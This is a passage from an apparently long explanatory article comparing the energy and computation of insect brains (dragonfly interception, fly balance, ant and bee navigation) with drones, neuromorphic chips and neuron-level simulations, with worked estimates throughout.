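Even if sixteen neurons each fired 100 times a second, they would use only about 0.09 µW in total, assuming the 57 pJ per spike calculated for a mammalian neuron. Most of the energy goes into finding the target among thousands of image points before these neurons receive the signal.

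### How many layers fit into 50 milliseconds

When its prey turns, a dragonfly responds after about 50 milliseconds, a figure that Frances Chance, a neuroscientist at Sandia National Laboratories, takes from studies of filmed flights. In *Lessons from a dragonfly's brain for neuromorphic computing* (2021), she uses it to estimate how many layers of neurons can calculate the turn. She allows 5 milliseconds for the muscles to produce force, 1 to 5 for a signal to cross a synapse, and 10 to 50 for a neuron to sum its inputs. With the shortest times, this gives

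(50 − 5) ÷ (10 + 1) ≈ 4 layers

If each neuron took 20 milliseconds to sum its inputs, only two layers would fit in the available time, and Chance tentatively suggests a range of two to four.

The anatomy suggests that this limit is not strict. A signal from the eye to the wings passes through at least six cells in a row: a photoreceptor, one cell in each of the three visual regions, a descending neuron and a motor neuron. Chance's estimate can still hold for the part of the circuit that calculates the turn if the other cells pass the signal on much faster. They probably can, because a strong input can make a neuron respond long before it has finished summing its inputs. The housefly antennae described earlier moved within as little as 13 milliseconds of a flash, although that signal also passed through several cells.

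The argument shows that the dragonfly can't use a long calculation in which each step depends on the one before, whereas the Crazyflie drone's microcontroller could run 8.4 million clock cycles in the same 50 milliseconds. But the argument doesn't limit how many neurons work in parallel in each layer, so we can't infer much from it about the circuit's size or energy use.

### Steering by a constant bearing

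Sailors know that if another ship stays at the same compass bearing while it gets closer, the two ships will collide. A dragonfly can use this rule to intercept prey by flying so that the direction from itself to the prey stays the same while the distance shrinks.

Suppose a fly is 40 cm directly above a dragonfly and flies to the right at 0.6 m/s, and the dragonfly flies at 1 m/s. To keep the fly directly overhead, the dragonfly also has to move right at 0.6 m/s. By Pythagoras, this leaves

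√(1² − 0.6²) = 0.8 m/s

for climbing, so it reaches the fly after 0.5 seconds, 30 cm to the right of where it started. Its path is a straight line 50 cm long. If the dragonfly always headed directly at the fly instead, it would follow a curve and need 0.625 seconds. Against prey as fast as itself, it could end up following behind without ever catching up.

The dragonfly doesn't have to calculate this path in advance, because any change in bearing shows which way to correct it. A conference abstract, *Guidance laws underlying prey capture in the dragonfly*, describes steering of this kind, which engineers call proportional navigation:

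sideways acceleration = N × own speed × rate of change of the bearing

N is a constant, usually between 3 and 5 in guided missiles. If the dragonfly in the example starts by flying straight up, the bearing at first changes by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5 radians a second. With N = 3, the dragonfly accelerates to the right at 4.5 m/s². As it gets onto a collision course, the bearing stops changing, so the acceleration falls to zero.

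Following this rule takes little computation because it doesn't require the prey's distance, size or speed, a map, or a search through possible paths. But the dragonfly has to separate the prey's movement from its own turning, because both shift the image on the eye.

Films of real hunts fit this rule fairly well. *Prey pursuit and interception in dragonflies* (Olberg, Worthington and Venator, 2000) analysed 36 flights and found that dragonflies headed for the point of interception by keeping the prey's image as still as possible on the retina. But *Strategies of Dragonfly Interception*, a conference poster from Sandia National Laboratories, reports that later work suggested they hold a constant bearing only in the last 100 milliseconds.

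### What prediction adds

A fly moving at 1 m/s travels 5 cm in the 50 milliseconds a dragonfly takes to respond, so a dragonfly that only reacted would always aim at where the fly had been. In 2014, Anthony Leonardo's group showed that dragonflies also predict how the prey and their own bodies will move. HHMI, the institute that runs his laboratory, says researchers had previously demonstrated such control only in vertebrates.

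A dragonfly's head movements are the clearest sign that it predicts where its prey's image is about to go. When the body turns, the head moves to compensate after about 4 milliseconds, according to the Sandia poster. Vision is too slow for that, so the dragonfly must be basing the prediction on its own steering commands or a sense of how its body is moving.

A dragonfly starts predicting its prey's movement before take-off. Lin and Leonardo found that a perched dragonfly first turns its head towards the prey, in about 54 milliseconds, and then follows it smoothly for about 300. It times its take-off for when the prey will pass overhead. In flight it stays below the prey, turns its body to match the prey's direction and keeps the image in the sharpest part of its eye. After that, it only has to match the prey's speed and climb, as in the example above. Flights were more likely to succeed when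 the dragonfly's gaze was well centred at take-off. The error averaged 3.8° in successful flights and 8.8° in those it gave up.

Prediction works less well on prey that changes direction often. Fruit flies rarely try to dodge, but their random turns help more of them escape. A feint can also easily mislead a predator that uses constant-bearing steering. Chance found in *Strategies of dragonfly interception* (2019) that mixtures of direct pursuit and constant-bearing steering worked better than constant-bearing steering alone against prey able to turn quickly.

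### A model network and its size

Chance built the steering calculation into a network in *Interception from a Dragonfly Neural Network Model* (2020). One group of units represents the position of the prey's image on the eye, and another represents the fixation point, the place on the eye where the dragonfly tries to hold that image. A third group multiplies every unit of the first by every unit of the second, and an output group adds up the products to get the turn. Chance calculated the connection weights directly, so the network needs no training. It computes

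turn = position of the prey's image − position of the fixation point

With the fixation point at the centre of the eye, the model flies straight at its prey. When both flew at 10 m/s, the model ended up behind the prey and had not caught it after 15 seconds. Chance's next version of the model shifts the fixation point after every turn, by the same amount as the turn but in the opposite direction. From the same starting positions, this version moved onto a nearly constant-bearing course and caught the prey after about 5.6 seconds.

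Chance shows individual flights but gives no success rate, so we can't compare the model's performance with that of real dragonflies, which catch 94% of fruit flies. The simulation leaves out the wings and treats the eye as a flat screen. It also gives the network the prey's position, so the network doesn't have to find the prey.

The network is very large for one that computes a subtraction. According to *Neuromorphic Processing and Sensing for Interception* (2020), three of the groups have 441 units each and the multiplying group has 194,481. If every multiplying unit connects to every output unit, that makes about 86 million connections. A version for Intel's Loihi chip replaced each unit with 256 spiking neurons, for a total of about 50 million, while a honeybee's brain has about 600,000 cells. This version would fill about 380 Loihi chips. It ran in a software simulation of Loihi, but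 only parts of it had run on the chip itself.

Chance's earlier model calculated the turns with ordinary formulas and produced almost identical flight paths. The network's size therefore comes from using a separate unit for every combination of two positions, and it isn't an estimate of how many neurons a dragonfly needs.

The energy measurements are for a much simpler network. Parker, Chance and Cardwell (2022), in *Benchmarking a Bio-inspired SNN on a Neuromorphic System*, ran a two-layer version with up to 1,800 neurons on Loihi and on an Intel Xeon processor. Loihi used 1,000 to 10,000 times less energy per time step. But they hadn't optimised the Xeon's program, and they measured only the energy used to update the network, not the energy needed to intercept a target.

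### Machines that track and detect

In 2013, Tobi Delbruck and Manuel Lang described a robot goalkeeper that tracked balls with an event camera and moved an arm into their path. It reacted within 3 milliseconds and used 4% of an ordinary computer's processing time. In 2020, Davide Falanga and colleagues flew a drone that used event cameras to dodge thrown objects, with 3.5 milliseconds between sensing and command. That delay is about a fourteenth of the dragonfly's 50 milliseconds, though the dragonfly's figure also includes the time its muscles take to respond. The drone carried a Jetson TX2 computer, which typically draws 7.5 W.

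Researchers have also used event cameras to detect drones. *Drone Detection Using a Low-Power Neuromorphic Virtual Tripwire* (Eldeborg Lundin, Winzell and colleagues, 2025) mentions one earlier system that produces 100 outputs a second on about 5 W, and another that produces 35 a second on 17 W. The first therefore uses about 50 mJ per output and the second about 490 mJ.

Their own detector uses far less. It runs on the Speck, a neuromorphic chip joined to an event camera of 128 × 128 pixels. The camera points up at the sky, and a spiking network detects whether a drone is in view but doesn't locate or track it. For comparison, the team trained an ordinary network with the same layout and estimated how much power it would use on an Nvidia TX1, an older GPU module.

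| Device | Idle power | Added by computing | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speck, with camera | 1.48 mW | 0.3–5.65 mW | 1.8–7.1 mW |
| TX1, without camera | 2,640 mW | 0.74 mW | 2,641 mW |

The GPU uses between 370 and 1,500 times as much total power as the Speck. A 37 watt-hour battery could run the Speck for between six months and 1.3 years, and the GPU for about 14 hours.

Nearly all of this difference is idle power. When a drone is in view, computing adds more to the Speck's power than to the GPU's, although the GPU's 0.74 mW is calculated assuming peak efficiency. The TX1 is also a poor choice for such a small network, which runs 20 times a second and needs only 5.6 million operations each time. At the 30 to 80 pJ per MAC measured for the GAP9 chip, the same work would take roughly 2 to 5 mW, plus idle power and the power for a camera. The Speck might still use less power, but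 probably not hundreds of times less.

The spiking network was also worse at detecting drones. The team couldn't train it well on all heights together, so they used a version trained only on drones flying at 10 metres. It worked well near that height but became unreliable above about 15 metres, while the ordinary network did well at all heights up to 25 metres. The test conditions were also fairly easy, because all the recordings came from a single overcast day. Eldeborg Lundin and colleagues write that "making fair comparisons of power consumption is hard", and note that their figure excludes the hardware for sending an alarm. They consider the loss of accuracy small compared with the energy saved.

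With its present lens, the detector starts to fail when a drone about 20 cm across is 15 metres away and spans roughly 0.8°. Dragonflies typically chase prey that spans 0.18° to 0.82°, so the detector starts to fail near the top of their range. A longer lens would make the drone look bigger, but the detector would see less of the sky.

### Finding the target and choosing the path

Detecting a target takes far more energy than choosing a path, as an estimate for the Crazyflie's microcontroller shows. Suppose that small-target detection takes ten arithmetic steps per pixel on a 128 × 128 image, and that choosing a path with the constant-bearing rule takes 20 steps in total. Both run 200 times a second, and each step takes three clock cycles, which use 0.6 nJ each.

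| Calculation | Steps per second | Power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detecting the target | 33 million | 59 mW |
| Choosing the path, by formula | 4,000 | 0.007 mW |
| Choosing the path, by Chance's network | 17 billion | 17 mW, on dedicated circuits at 1 pJ a step |

These figures leave out the camera, idle power and a gyroscope to measure the drone's own turning. With the formula, detecting the target takes about 8,000 times as much power as choosing the path. The ratio could easily be off by a factor of ten, but detection would still take nearly all the energy, because it has to process every pixel, while the steering rule needs only the target's bearing and how that bearing changes. A better steering method can therefore save very little energy in a machine like this, although it may intercept more targets.

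### Can a machine do the whole job?

None of the machines described here does everything a dragonfly does. The Speck detects drones but doesn't steer, the goalkeeper moves along one line on the ground, and Falanga's drone avoids objects instead of catching them. *Biologically Inspired Interception on an Unmanned System* (Chance, Little and colleagues, 2021) describes the closest match, a vehicle guided to a moving target by a steering method based on neurons, using only a camera to find and follow the target. The paper presents it as a proof of concept, and its summary gives no size, power or success rate. Guided missiles and interceptor drones also catch moving targets, but they weigh kilograms, while a dragonfly weighs well under a gram.

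We have no measurement of a dragonfly brain's power. The photoreceptors that a blowfly uses to see motion need about 34 µW, and large dragonflies have several times as many facets, so a reasonable guess is that their eyes and brain together use 0.1 to 0.5 mW. On that estimate, the Speck would use 4 to 70 times as much power for detection alone, with lower resolution and without choosing between targets.

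The electronics for a small interceptor may still be feasible. A Speck and a Crazyflie's microcontroller together draw little more than 0.1 W, and the microcontroller could run the steering rule with almost no extra energy. The difficult part would be detecting targets a pixel or two wide while the drone is turning. The Speck's tests didn't cover this, because the camera was fixed and pointed at a plain sky.

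## Balancing, steering and finding the way

Flying animals and drones control their movement in layers. The fastest layer keeps them level, a slower one sets speed and direction, and the slowest finds the way to a goal. Keeping level takes the least energy because it uses a few numbers from a gyroscope, while steering and navigation use images and memory.

### Keeping a drone level

Most drones keep level with a PID controller, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms. Many times a second, it subtracts the drone's actual angle from the desired one to get the error e, and calculates

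correction = K_P × e + K_I × ∫ e dt + K_D × de/dt

The first term grows with the error. The second adds up past errors, so it removes a small but lasting one, such as the tilt that an off-centre battery causes. The third responds to how fast the error is changing and stops the drone from swinging past its target. The constants K set the strength of each term. *Spiking Neural Network Control of a Flapping-Wing Robot on Resource-Constrained Hardware* (El Filali, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.6, 0.55 and 0.05 for the pitch (the nose-up or nose-down angle) of a 26 g robot butterfly. If the robot's nose is 10° too low, its past errors add up to 5 degree-seconds, and the error is shrinking by 20° a second, the correction is 6 + 2.75 − 1 = 7.75°. The robot shifts the middle of its wing stroke by that angle.

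On the Crazyflie drone, one set of PID controllers turns errors in angle into desired rates of rotation, and a second set turns errors in those rates into torques. Stroobants, De Wagter and de Croon (2024), in *Neuromorphic Attitude Estimation and Control*, counted about 28 additions and 52 multiplications for one update. Estimating the drone's angle from its motion sensors takes another 15 to 30 multiplications. Assuming that a 32-bit multiplication takes 37 times the energy of an integer addition, the whole update is equivalent to

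(52 + 30) × 37 + 28 ≈ 3,000 additions

This takes very little computing. Running 110 operations 500 times a second, at three clock cycles each, would take about 0.1 mW on the Crazyflie's STM32F4. The drone draws about 7.5 W in flight, nearly all of it for the motors.

Replacing such a small calculation with a spiking network can't save much energy, and Stroobants and colleagues didn't expect it to. They wanted a spiking autopilot that could later share one chip with vision, where they expect much larger savings. They trained a network of 430 neurons to imitate the Crazyflie's own controller and then removed the 100 that contributed least. If every neuron fired at every step, an update would take 42,500 additions. Only 15–20% fire, which reduces the count to about 7,500, or 2.5 times the equivalent count for the PID controller.

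The team's description of this as the same order of magnitude is true only of the arithmetic circuits themselves. A microcontroller like the STM32F4 uses about 0.6 nJ per clock cycle, some 160 times the energy of the multiplication, so on that chip an addition takes about as much energy as a multiplication. The number of operations is therefore the better measure there, and the spiking network needs about 70 times as many.

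The network flew the drone from an extra microcontroller board, which brought the total weight to 35 g. When the drone had to roll 10° one way and then the other, its angle was off by 3.0° on average, compared with 2.7° under the standard controller. Early versions made the drone oscillate because spiking neurons take time to add up their inputs, which delayed the output by five or six steps (10 to 12 milliseconds). The team reduced the oscillations by training the network to predict the PID controller's output six steps later.

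The number of spikes also depends on how the neurons are connected. In *Towards Design of Efficient Neuromorphic Controllers*, Scheres, Steur and Heemels (2026) examined a simple design in which separate neurons link each sensor to each motor. These neurons can fire often while their effects cancel out. Combining the sensor signals before they reach the neurons gives the same control and, in a system with two sensors and two motors, halves the number of neurons. De Croon and colleagues mention an earlier spiking PID controller that used far more neurons, 40,000, to control a quadrotor arm that could turn about only one axis.

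### Flapping wings

The robot butterfly also needs a rhythm for its wings. A short formula provides it:

wing angle = A × sin(2πft) + offset

A is the size of the stroke and f is its frequency, normally 3.25 beats a second. The same offset on both wings raises or lowers the robot's nose, and opposite offsets turn it left or right.

Animals produce rhythms like this with small circuits called central pattern generators. The simplest needs only two spiking neurons, according to Scheres and colleagues. If each neuron inhibits the other and tires after firing for a while, the two take turns firing.

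Separating the rhythm from the corrections made the robot's control easier to learn. El Filali and colleagues first trained a spiking network to produce the complete wing commands. It reproduced them well near 3.25 beats a second, but its output became irregular at 2, 3 and 4 beats a second. A second network calculated only the offset, while the formula supplied the rhythm. This kept the robot on course in free flight, with average errors of 6.3° in pitch and 8.9° in heading.

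The spiking networks ran on an ordinary microcontroller that costs about five dollars. They added 27 mW to the board's power and took 680 microseconds per update, while conventional networks of the same size added 33 mW and took 1,059 microseconds. But the team hadn't optimised the conventional version. When both used the chip's instructions for handling several numbers at once, the spiking networks took 558 microseconds and the conventional ones took 649. The team didn't measure the power again.

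The benchmark also leaves out the PID controller that both kinds of network imitate. 680 microseconds is about 163,000 cycles at the chip's 240 million cycles a second. A PID controller and a standard filter for estimating the angle should need a few thousand at most. Spiking may reduce the energy a neural network uses here, but a neural network still uses more energy than the job requires.

A fruit fly's wings beat about 200 times a second, but the roughly two dozen motor neurons that supply its power muscles each fire only about five times a second. The muscles form two sets that contract when stretched, and each set stretches the other, so the neurons have to keep the muscles active but don't have to time each wingbeat. At the 57 pJ per spike calculated for mammals, the neurons' spikes would take about 7 nW in total.

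The fly relies mainly on its halteres to stay level. They beat in time with the wings. When the body turns, inertia bends the halteres sideways, and sensors at their base respond. Some of these sensory neurons connect directly to the motor neuron of a steering muscle, so a correction can start after a single synapse. Similar sensors on the wings detect how the wings bend.

In 2015, Tsevi Beatus and colleagues glued tiny magnets to fruit flies and used a magnetic pulse to roll them over in mid-air. The flies began to correct their roll within about 5 milliseconds, and the proportional and integral terms of a PID controller described most of their corrections well. A fly's reflex and a drone's controller therefore do similar jobs, although the fit doesn't show that the fly's neurons calculate those terms separately.

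### Why the cerebellum has so many neurons

The human cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement, contains about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, or 80%. That seems far too many if balancing takes only about a hundred operations per update. But most of them are tiny granule cells, and the cerebellum makes up only about a tenth of the brain's mass. If its power use is proportional to its mass, it uses about 2 W.

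Basic balance doesn't need most of these neurons. A few people are born without a cerebellum and still learn to stand and walk, though late and unsteadily, so circuits in the brainstem and spinal cord must be able to control much of standing and walking. The cerebellum makes movements smooth and accurate, and adjusts them when the body or a tool changes. It also takes part in language and other tasks that have little to do with movement.

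Balancing is harder for a person than for a drone partly because of delay. A signal from the foot takes around 40 milliseconds to reach the brain, while the Crazyflie's controller runs every 2 milliseconds. A lag of just 10 to 12 milliseconds made the spiking drone oscillate until its network learned to predict. Most researchers think the cerebellum makes similar predictions for a body with hundreds of muscles. Its neuron count therefore reflects learning and prediction across many tasks, and is a poor guide to the resources balancing requires.

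### The Delft drone

Estimating speed from images takes much more computing than keeping level. *Fully neuromorphic vision and control for autonomous drone flight* (Paredes-Vallés, Hagenaars and colleagues, 2023) describes a quadrotor from Delft University of Technology that weighs 1 kg and measures 35 cm across. An event camera points at the floor, and a spiking network running on a USB stick with two of Intel's Loihi neuromorphic chips estimates the drone's motion.

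To fit the network onto the stick, the team used only the four corners of the image, each reduced to 16 × 16 pixels. Each corner has its own copy of a network with 7,200 neurons and 506,400 synapses, for a total of 28,800 neurons and about 2 million synapses. About 200 times a second, each copy takes in up to 90 new events and estimates the optic flow in its corner, which is the speed and direction of the image's motion. If the floor is flat, these four estimates are enough to work out how the drone is moving and turning.

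A camera alone can't distinguish slow movement near the floor from fast movement high above it. It gives only speed divided by height, so a drone moving at 1 m/s, 2 m up, gets the value 0.5 per second. That is enough for landing. If the drone holds its rate of descent at 0.5 per second, it slows down as it gets lower, and its height follows

height = starting height × e^(−0.5t)

From 2.5 m, it reaches 25 cm after 4.6 seconds. Honeybees also use this expansion of the image to land.

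The team trained the network on 25 minutes of recordings from the drone's own camera, without giving it the correct answers. As an edge moves, it leaves a trail of events. Shifting each event back along the path the network estimates gathers the trail into a sharp edge if the estimate is right, but leaves it blurred if the estimate is wrong, so the network was trained to reduce the blur. The steering step is a single layer of weights that turns the motion estimates, together with the drone's tilt, into commands for thrust and angle. The team evolved these weights in a simulator and used them on the real drone without further training.

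The drone could hover, land and move sideways without an external positioning system. But the evolved controller was too weak for fast sideways flight, barely reaching 0.5 per second and never reaching 1. A hand-tuned controller with proportional and integral terms performed better using the same motion estimates. With this controller, the drone flew squares and a fairly straight line while slowly spinning. It also landed under flickering lights, and failed only when the room was so dark that the camera produced almost no events.

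The spiking network's average error in optic flow was 50% larger than that of the best conventional network the team tested. The conventional network processed the whole image, but restricting it to the same corners and number of events as the spiking network made it only 3% worse. Some of the spiking network's loss in accuracy came from simplifying its connections to fit the chip. A spiking network with richer connections had an error only 25% larger, even at the chip's low precision.

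### Reworking the energy figures

The project's best-known result is that one pass through the network takes 27 microjoules (µJ). The team compared Loihi with a Jetson Nano, a small Nvidia GPU module, and calculated the energy from delta power, which excludes the power each board draws when idle. The table also gives the energy calculated from total power, for the recording with the fastest motion.

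| Board | Running power | Passes per second | Energy per pass, delta power | Energy per pass, total power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loihi | 0.946 W | 274 | 0.027 mJ | 3.5 mJ |
| Jetson Nano, 5 W mode | 2.238 W | 14 | 86 mJ | 160 mJ |
| Jetson Nano, 10 W mode | 2.991 W | 25 | 77 mJ | 120 mJ |

Loihi uses about 3,000 times less energy than the Jetson Nano in its 5 W mode if we count only delta power, the power drawn above idle. The ratio falls to about 46 if we count total power, because idle power makes up more than 99% of the Loihi board's total.

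Using total power is unfair to Loihi in one respect, because the team measured its power on a laboratory board with 32 Loihi chips, while the drone carries two. If idle power is proportional to the number of chips, two would draw about 66 mW while running, or 0.24 mJ per pass, which would make Loihi about 660 times as efficient as the Jetson Nano. This estimate leaves out the rest of the USB stick, and none of the figures include the small conventional computer that passes data between the drone's camera and the stick.

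More importantly, the comparison is unfair to the GPU because the Jetson Nano had to simulate the spiking network in software, which it does very slowly. The team notes that a conventional network would run more efficiently on it. The GAP9, the low-power chip for small robots, would be a better comparison. A conventional network with the same 2 million connections needs about 2 million MACs per pass. At the 30 to 80 pJ per MAC measured on the GAP9 for other networks, that is 0.06 to 0.16 mJ including idle power, slightly less than the estimate for two Loihi chips. This rough calculation suggests that most of the 3,000-fold advantage comes from leaving out idle power and from using the Jetson Nano for comparison.

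When *Science Robotics* published the work in 2024, the team's laboratory, MAVLab, gave a very different figure. Its short online summary, *Fully neuromorphic vision and control for autonomous drone flight*, reports that the network runs up to 64 times faster on Loihi than on a GPU and uses "three times less energy". The factor of three matches the ratio of the two boards' running power, 2.99 W to 0.95 W. If the figure comes from that ratio, it compares power rather than energy and does not account for the many more passes Loihi completes in the same time.

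Even at 27 µJ per pass, 200 passes a second take 5.4 mW. That is about 5,000 times the power of a fruit fly's whole brain, and about 20,000 times the estimated power of the part that detects motion.

### Flying to a goal

Jiang, Zhou and Fang (2026), in *Towards bio-inspired visual navigation*, used the same kind of USB stick for a harder task, flying a drone to a target point behind obstacles. One spiking network estimates distances from an event camera, and a second uses those distances, the drone's speed and the direction of the target to choose the next point to fly to.

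In simulation, the spiking networks reached the target in 139 of 144 flights, the same number as conventional networks with the same layout. The real drone succeeded in seven of ten flights indoors and nine of ten outdoors. Jiang and colleagues attribute the failures to the camera's narrow view and to poor distance measurements in the training data.

They measured the energy of the second network only, again by delta power.

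| Hardware | Network | Decisions per second | Energy per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loihi USB stick | spiking | 172 | 0.81 mJ |
| Jetson Orin NX, 10 W mode | conventional | 649 | 3.02 mJ |
| Jetson Orin NX, 25 W mode | conventional | 805 | 6.55 mJ |
| RTX 4090 desktop graphics card | conventional | 2,078 | 20.69 mJ |

This is a fairer comparison than the Delft team's, because each chip runs a network suited to it. Loihi's advantage over a GPU module falls from about 3,000-fold to between four- and eightfold. Idle power could still change the result in either direction. At 172 decisions a second, the Orin NX in its 10 W mode would be busy only about a quarter of the time, and would probably use more energy while idle than while computing.

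The first network, which estimates distances, does far more computation, and its energy figure is calculated from operation counts. Jiang and colleagues report that the spiking version uses 19.57% of the energy of the conventional one. Both versions perform about 563 million operations per pass, so the whole saving comes from assuming 0.9 pJ for each addition in the spiking network and 4.6 pJ for each multiply-accumulate operation in the conventional one (0.9 ÷ 4.6 ≈ 19.57%). By this count, sparse activity, which is supposed to be a main advantage of spiking networks, saved no operations.

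The flying system didn't save this energy. The distance network was too large for Loihi, so it ran as a simulation on an Orin NX aboard the drone. The Loihi stick stayed on the ground, connected to a desktop-type computer that exchanged data with the drone by radio. The drone also used an ordinary camera to track its position.

### Drones that weigh less than 50 grams

The smallest research drones can't carry an Orin NX. Zango and Lan estimate that a drone under 50 g has about 100 to 200 mW for all its electronics, or 5–15% of its total power. Specialised chips can do parts of the job within that limit. The GAP8, an older relative of the GAP9, can run a network that finds a person's position relative to the drone in up to 135 images a second while drawing 86 mW, or about 0.64 mJ per image.

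Navion, a research chip, tracks a drone's own movement by combining images from two cameras with data from motion sensors. This normally takes a much larger processor, but Navion can do it on little power because it is designed for that one calculation. It handles up to 171 image pairs a second on 24 mW, and at ordinary rates it needs only 2 mW, excluding the cameras.

A simpler method can also make up for a weak processor. De Croon and colleagues describe a swarm of small drones that explored unknown rooms and returned to their starting point using only microcontrollers like the STM32F4. Each drone switched between a few simple behaviours, such as following a wall, without building a map. It could navigate back to the base station but not to other places.

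### How ants and bees find their way home

A desert ant may wander for hundreds of metres in search of food and then walk home in a straight line. It does this mainly by path integration, which means keeping a running total of its movements. For every short stretch it walks, it adds

eastward = distance × sin(heading)
northward = distance × cos(heading)

with the heading measured clockwise from north. After 100 m east and 50 m north, home is 112 m away, in a direction 63° west of south.

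The arithmetic would use only roughly 1 µW on a microcontroller, at ten updates a second and about 50 operations per update. Measuring heading and distance is harder. Ants get their heading from the pattern of polarised light in the sky. They measure distance by their steps, as Matthias Wittlinger and colleagues showed in 2006 by fitting ants with stilts after they had reached the food. On the way home, the ants took longer steps and walked too far. Honeybees judge distance from the optic flow during flight, much as the Delft drone estimates its motion, although the bees have to allow for their height.

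Errors build up along the way. A compass that is off by 2° puts an ant 3.5 m to the side after 100 m, too far to find a nest entrance a few centimetres wide. Ants and bees therefore also remember what places look like. Bees and wasps fly around the nest to learn its surroundings before they leave.

Biologists still disagree about how insects use these memories. One theory holds that an ant compares its view with stored snapshots and moves to reduce the difference. Another holds that the ant only senses how familiar a view is, so from time to time it turns on the spot and then walks in the most familiar direction. The second method takes less computing because the ant rotates its body instead of a remembered image.

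Robots that copy these methods need little memory. De Croon and colleagues cite one that followed outdoor routes of about 100 m using 3 megabytes per kilometre, while a detailed three-dimensional map typically takes hundreds of megabytes for a single room. If each synapse stores 2 to 4.7 bits, 3 megabytes would take about 5 to 12 million synapses, and even a fruit fly's brain has about 130 million. The STM32F4's 192 kilobytes could hold only 64 m of such a route.

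In 2024, Tom van Dijk, Guido de Croon and colleagues in Delft solved that problem with a 56 g drone. On the outward route, it stored highly compressed panoramic images, spaced as far apart as path integration allowed. On the way back, it used path integration to get close to each image's location and then used the image to correct its position. It retraced routes of up to 100 m with less than 20 bytes of memory per metre.

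The next table shows the range of power used by these systems and a bee. It doesn't rank them by efficiency because their jobs differ.

| System | Job | Power | What the figure covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honeybee | flight, foraging and finding the way home | 0.007–0.015 mW | brain only, estimated |
| Navion | tracking the drone's own movement | 2–24 mW | chip only |
| GAP8 | finding a person's position | 86 mW | processor only |
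| Loihi, 32-chip board | estimating motion over a flat floor | 946 mW | board, including idle power |
| Jetson Orin NX | choosing a path around obstacles | 1,958 mW | delta power only, 10 W mode |

Navion uses at least 130 times as much power as the bee's brain to do one part of what that brain does. But even at 24 mW, Navion would use only about 0.3% of the power the Crazyflie drone draws in flight, so a more efficient chip would barely lengthen the drone's flights unless it also made the drone lighter.

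### What small robots can't do yet

No published robot the size of the Crazyflie navigates as well as a bee. Many times a day, bees forage kilometres from the hive, in wind and changing light, and return to an entrance a few centimetres wide. They remember several feeding places and learn new ones. Some insects can also travel directly between two feeding places by a route they have never taken. A small drone can retrace a route of about 100 m, but it can't yet do all of this by itself outdoors.

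In 2022, de Croon and colleagues found no study in which insect-inspired navigation worked reliably over long distances and periods in large natural environments. The 2024 drone partly achieved this. In 2026, Zango and Lan still listed long flights and avoiding moving obstacles among the main gaps for drones this small. The Crazyflie can fly for only about seven minutes, so it could not make a long foraging trip even with perfect navigation.

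Insects also combine abilities that engineers have mostly demonstrated one at a time. Drones have landed by optic flow, followed routes and avoided thrown balls, but usually with separate programs and often in surroundings chosen to suit the method. Running all the programs on one drone would require more computing and leave less room for error in each. Estimates based on single tasks therefore understate the power a robot bee would need.

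### Racing against human pilots

In drone racing, a person and a machine can fly the same course with the same kind of aircraft. Human pilots steer from the ground, wearing goggles that show the view from the drone's camera. In 2023, Elia Kaufmann, Davide Scaramuzza and colleagues described Swift, a drone that flew itself using only onboard sensors and computing. It won 15 of 25 races against three champion pilots. Its fastest three-lap run took about 17.5 seconds, half a second less than the best human run.

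Swift carried a Jetson TX2, which typically draws 7.5 W, so its computer used about 130 J in that run. The pilot's brain used about 360 J in 18 seconds, counting the whole brain as in the speech comparison. Swift's computer therefore used just over a third as much energy, and Swift was slightly faster. This is one of the few cases in which the machine and the human did the same job to a similar standard.

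But the two didn't receive the same information. Swift had motion sensors and was given the positions of the gates in advance. A pilot on the ground can't feel the drone turn and has to judge everything from the video. Swift also reacted in about 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for an expert pilot. The pilots did have the advantage of seeing 120 images a second, while Swift used only 30.

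Swift learned to fly one course in simulation, with some measurements from the real drone used to correct the simulator. The pilots had a week to practise on the course and years of experience on others. They could often continue after hitting a gate or when the light changed, whereas the team hadn't trained Swift to recover from a crash. The energy figures exclude the energy used for all of this learning.

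Swift's decisions took very little computing. The network that chose its commands had two layers of 128 units, so each decision took about 20,000 MACs. At 100 decisions a second and 30 to 80 pJ per MAC, a GAP9 could run the network on 0.06 to 0.16 mW. Seeing took far more computing than choosing a path, as it does when a dragonfly hunts. Nearly all of Swift's remaining computing went into finding the gates in the images and estimating where the drone was.

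In April 2025, an autonomous drone from Delft won a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi against human pilots, including three former champions of a professional racing league. It had a single forward-looking camera and reached almost 96 km/h. Its computer was a Jetson Orin NX, the same type that Jiang and colleagues ran in 10 W and 25 W modes, so it may have drawn between half as much power as a pilot's brain and slightly more than the brain does. A racing drone's motors draw hundreds of watts, so its designers have little reason to save a few watts on the computer. The computer's power draw therefore doesn't show how little power autonomous racing needs.

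## Simulating nervous systems neuron by neuron

The machines described so far do an animal's job in whatever way suits their hardware. A neuron-by-neuron simulation copies the animal's circuit, even the neurons and connections that a particular task doesn't need. This usually takes far more computing. Detecting motion across a fruit fly's eyes with Hassenstein and Reichardt's formula took about 3 million arithmetic steps a second. The fly uses roughly 30,000 neurons for this, and simulating them in steps of 0.1 milliseconds takes 300 million neuron updates a second, not counting the computation needed for spikes.

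Neuroscientists accept this energy use because they want to know how the circuit works. A simulation's energy use is therefore weak evidence of how much energy a machine needs to see or steer, but it shows how poorly computers suit the way brains are wired.

### How a simulation advances

Most large simulations use a very simple neuron, called leaky integrate-and-fire. In a model of the fruit fly's brain that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, each neuron has only a voltage v and a recent input g, both in millivolts (mV) above their resting values. In every time step Δt, the program calculates

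new v = v + Δt × (g − v) ÷ 20 ms
new g = g − Δt × g ÷ 5 ms

If v passes 7 mV, the neuron fires, v and g return to zero, and its inputs have no effect for 2.2 ms. The spike reaches its targets after 1.8 ms. It raises a target's g by 0.275 mV for each synapse between the two neurons, or lowers it by the same amount if the synapses are inhibitory. A spike through ten excitatory synapses adds 2.75 mV to g, and the target's v rises to a peak of 0.43 mV about 9 ms later. About 160 synapses would have to act at once to make a resting neuron fire.

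A large network has to run on many processor cores. Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, divide each simulation cycle into four phases. Each core first updates its own neurons and records which ones fired. The cores then pack these spikes into lists and exchange the lists. Finally, each core looks up the stored synapses for every spike it receives and adds their weights to the inputs of the target neurons. The cycle typically repeats 10,000 times for each simulated second.

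### A square millimetre of cortex

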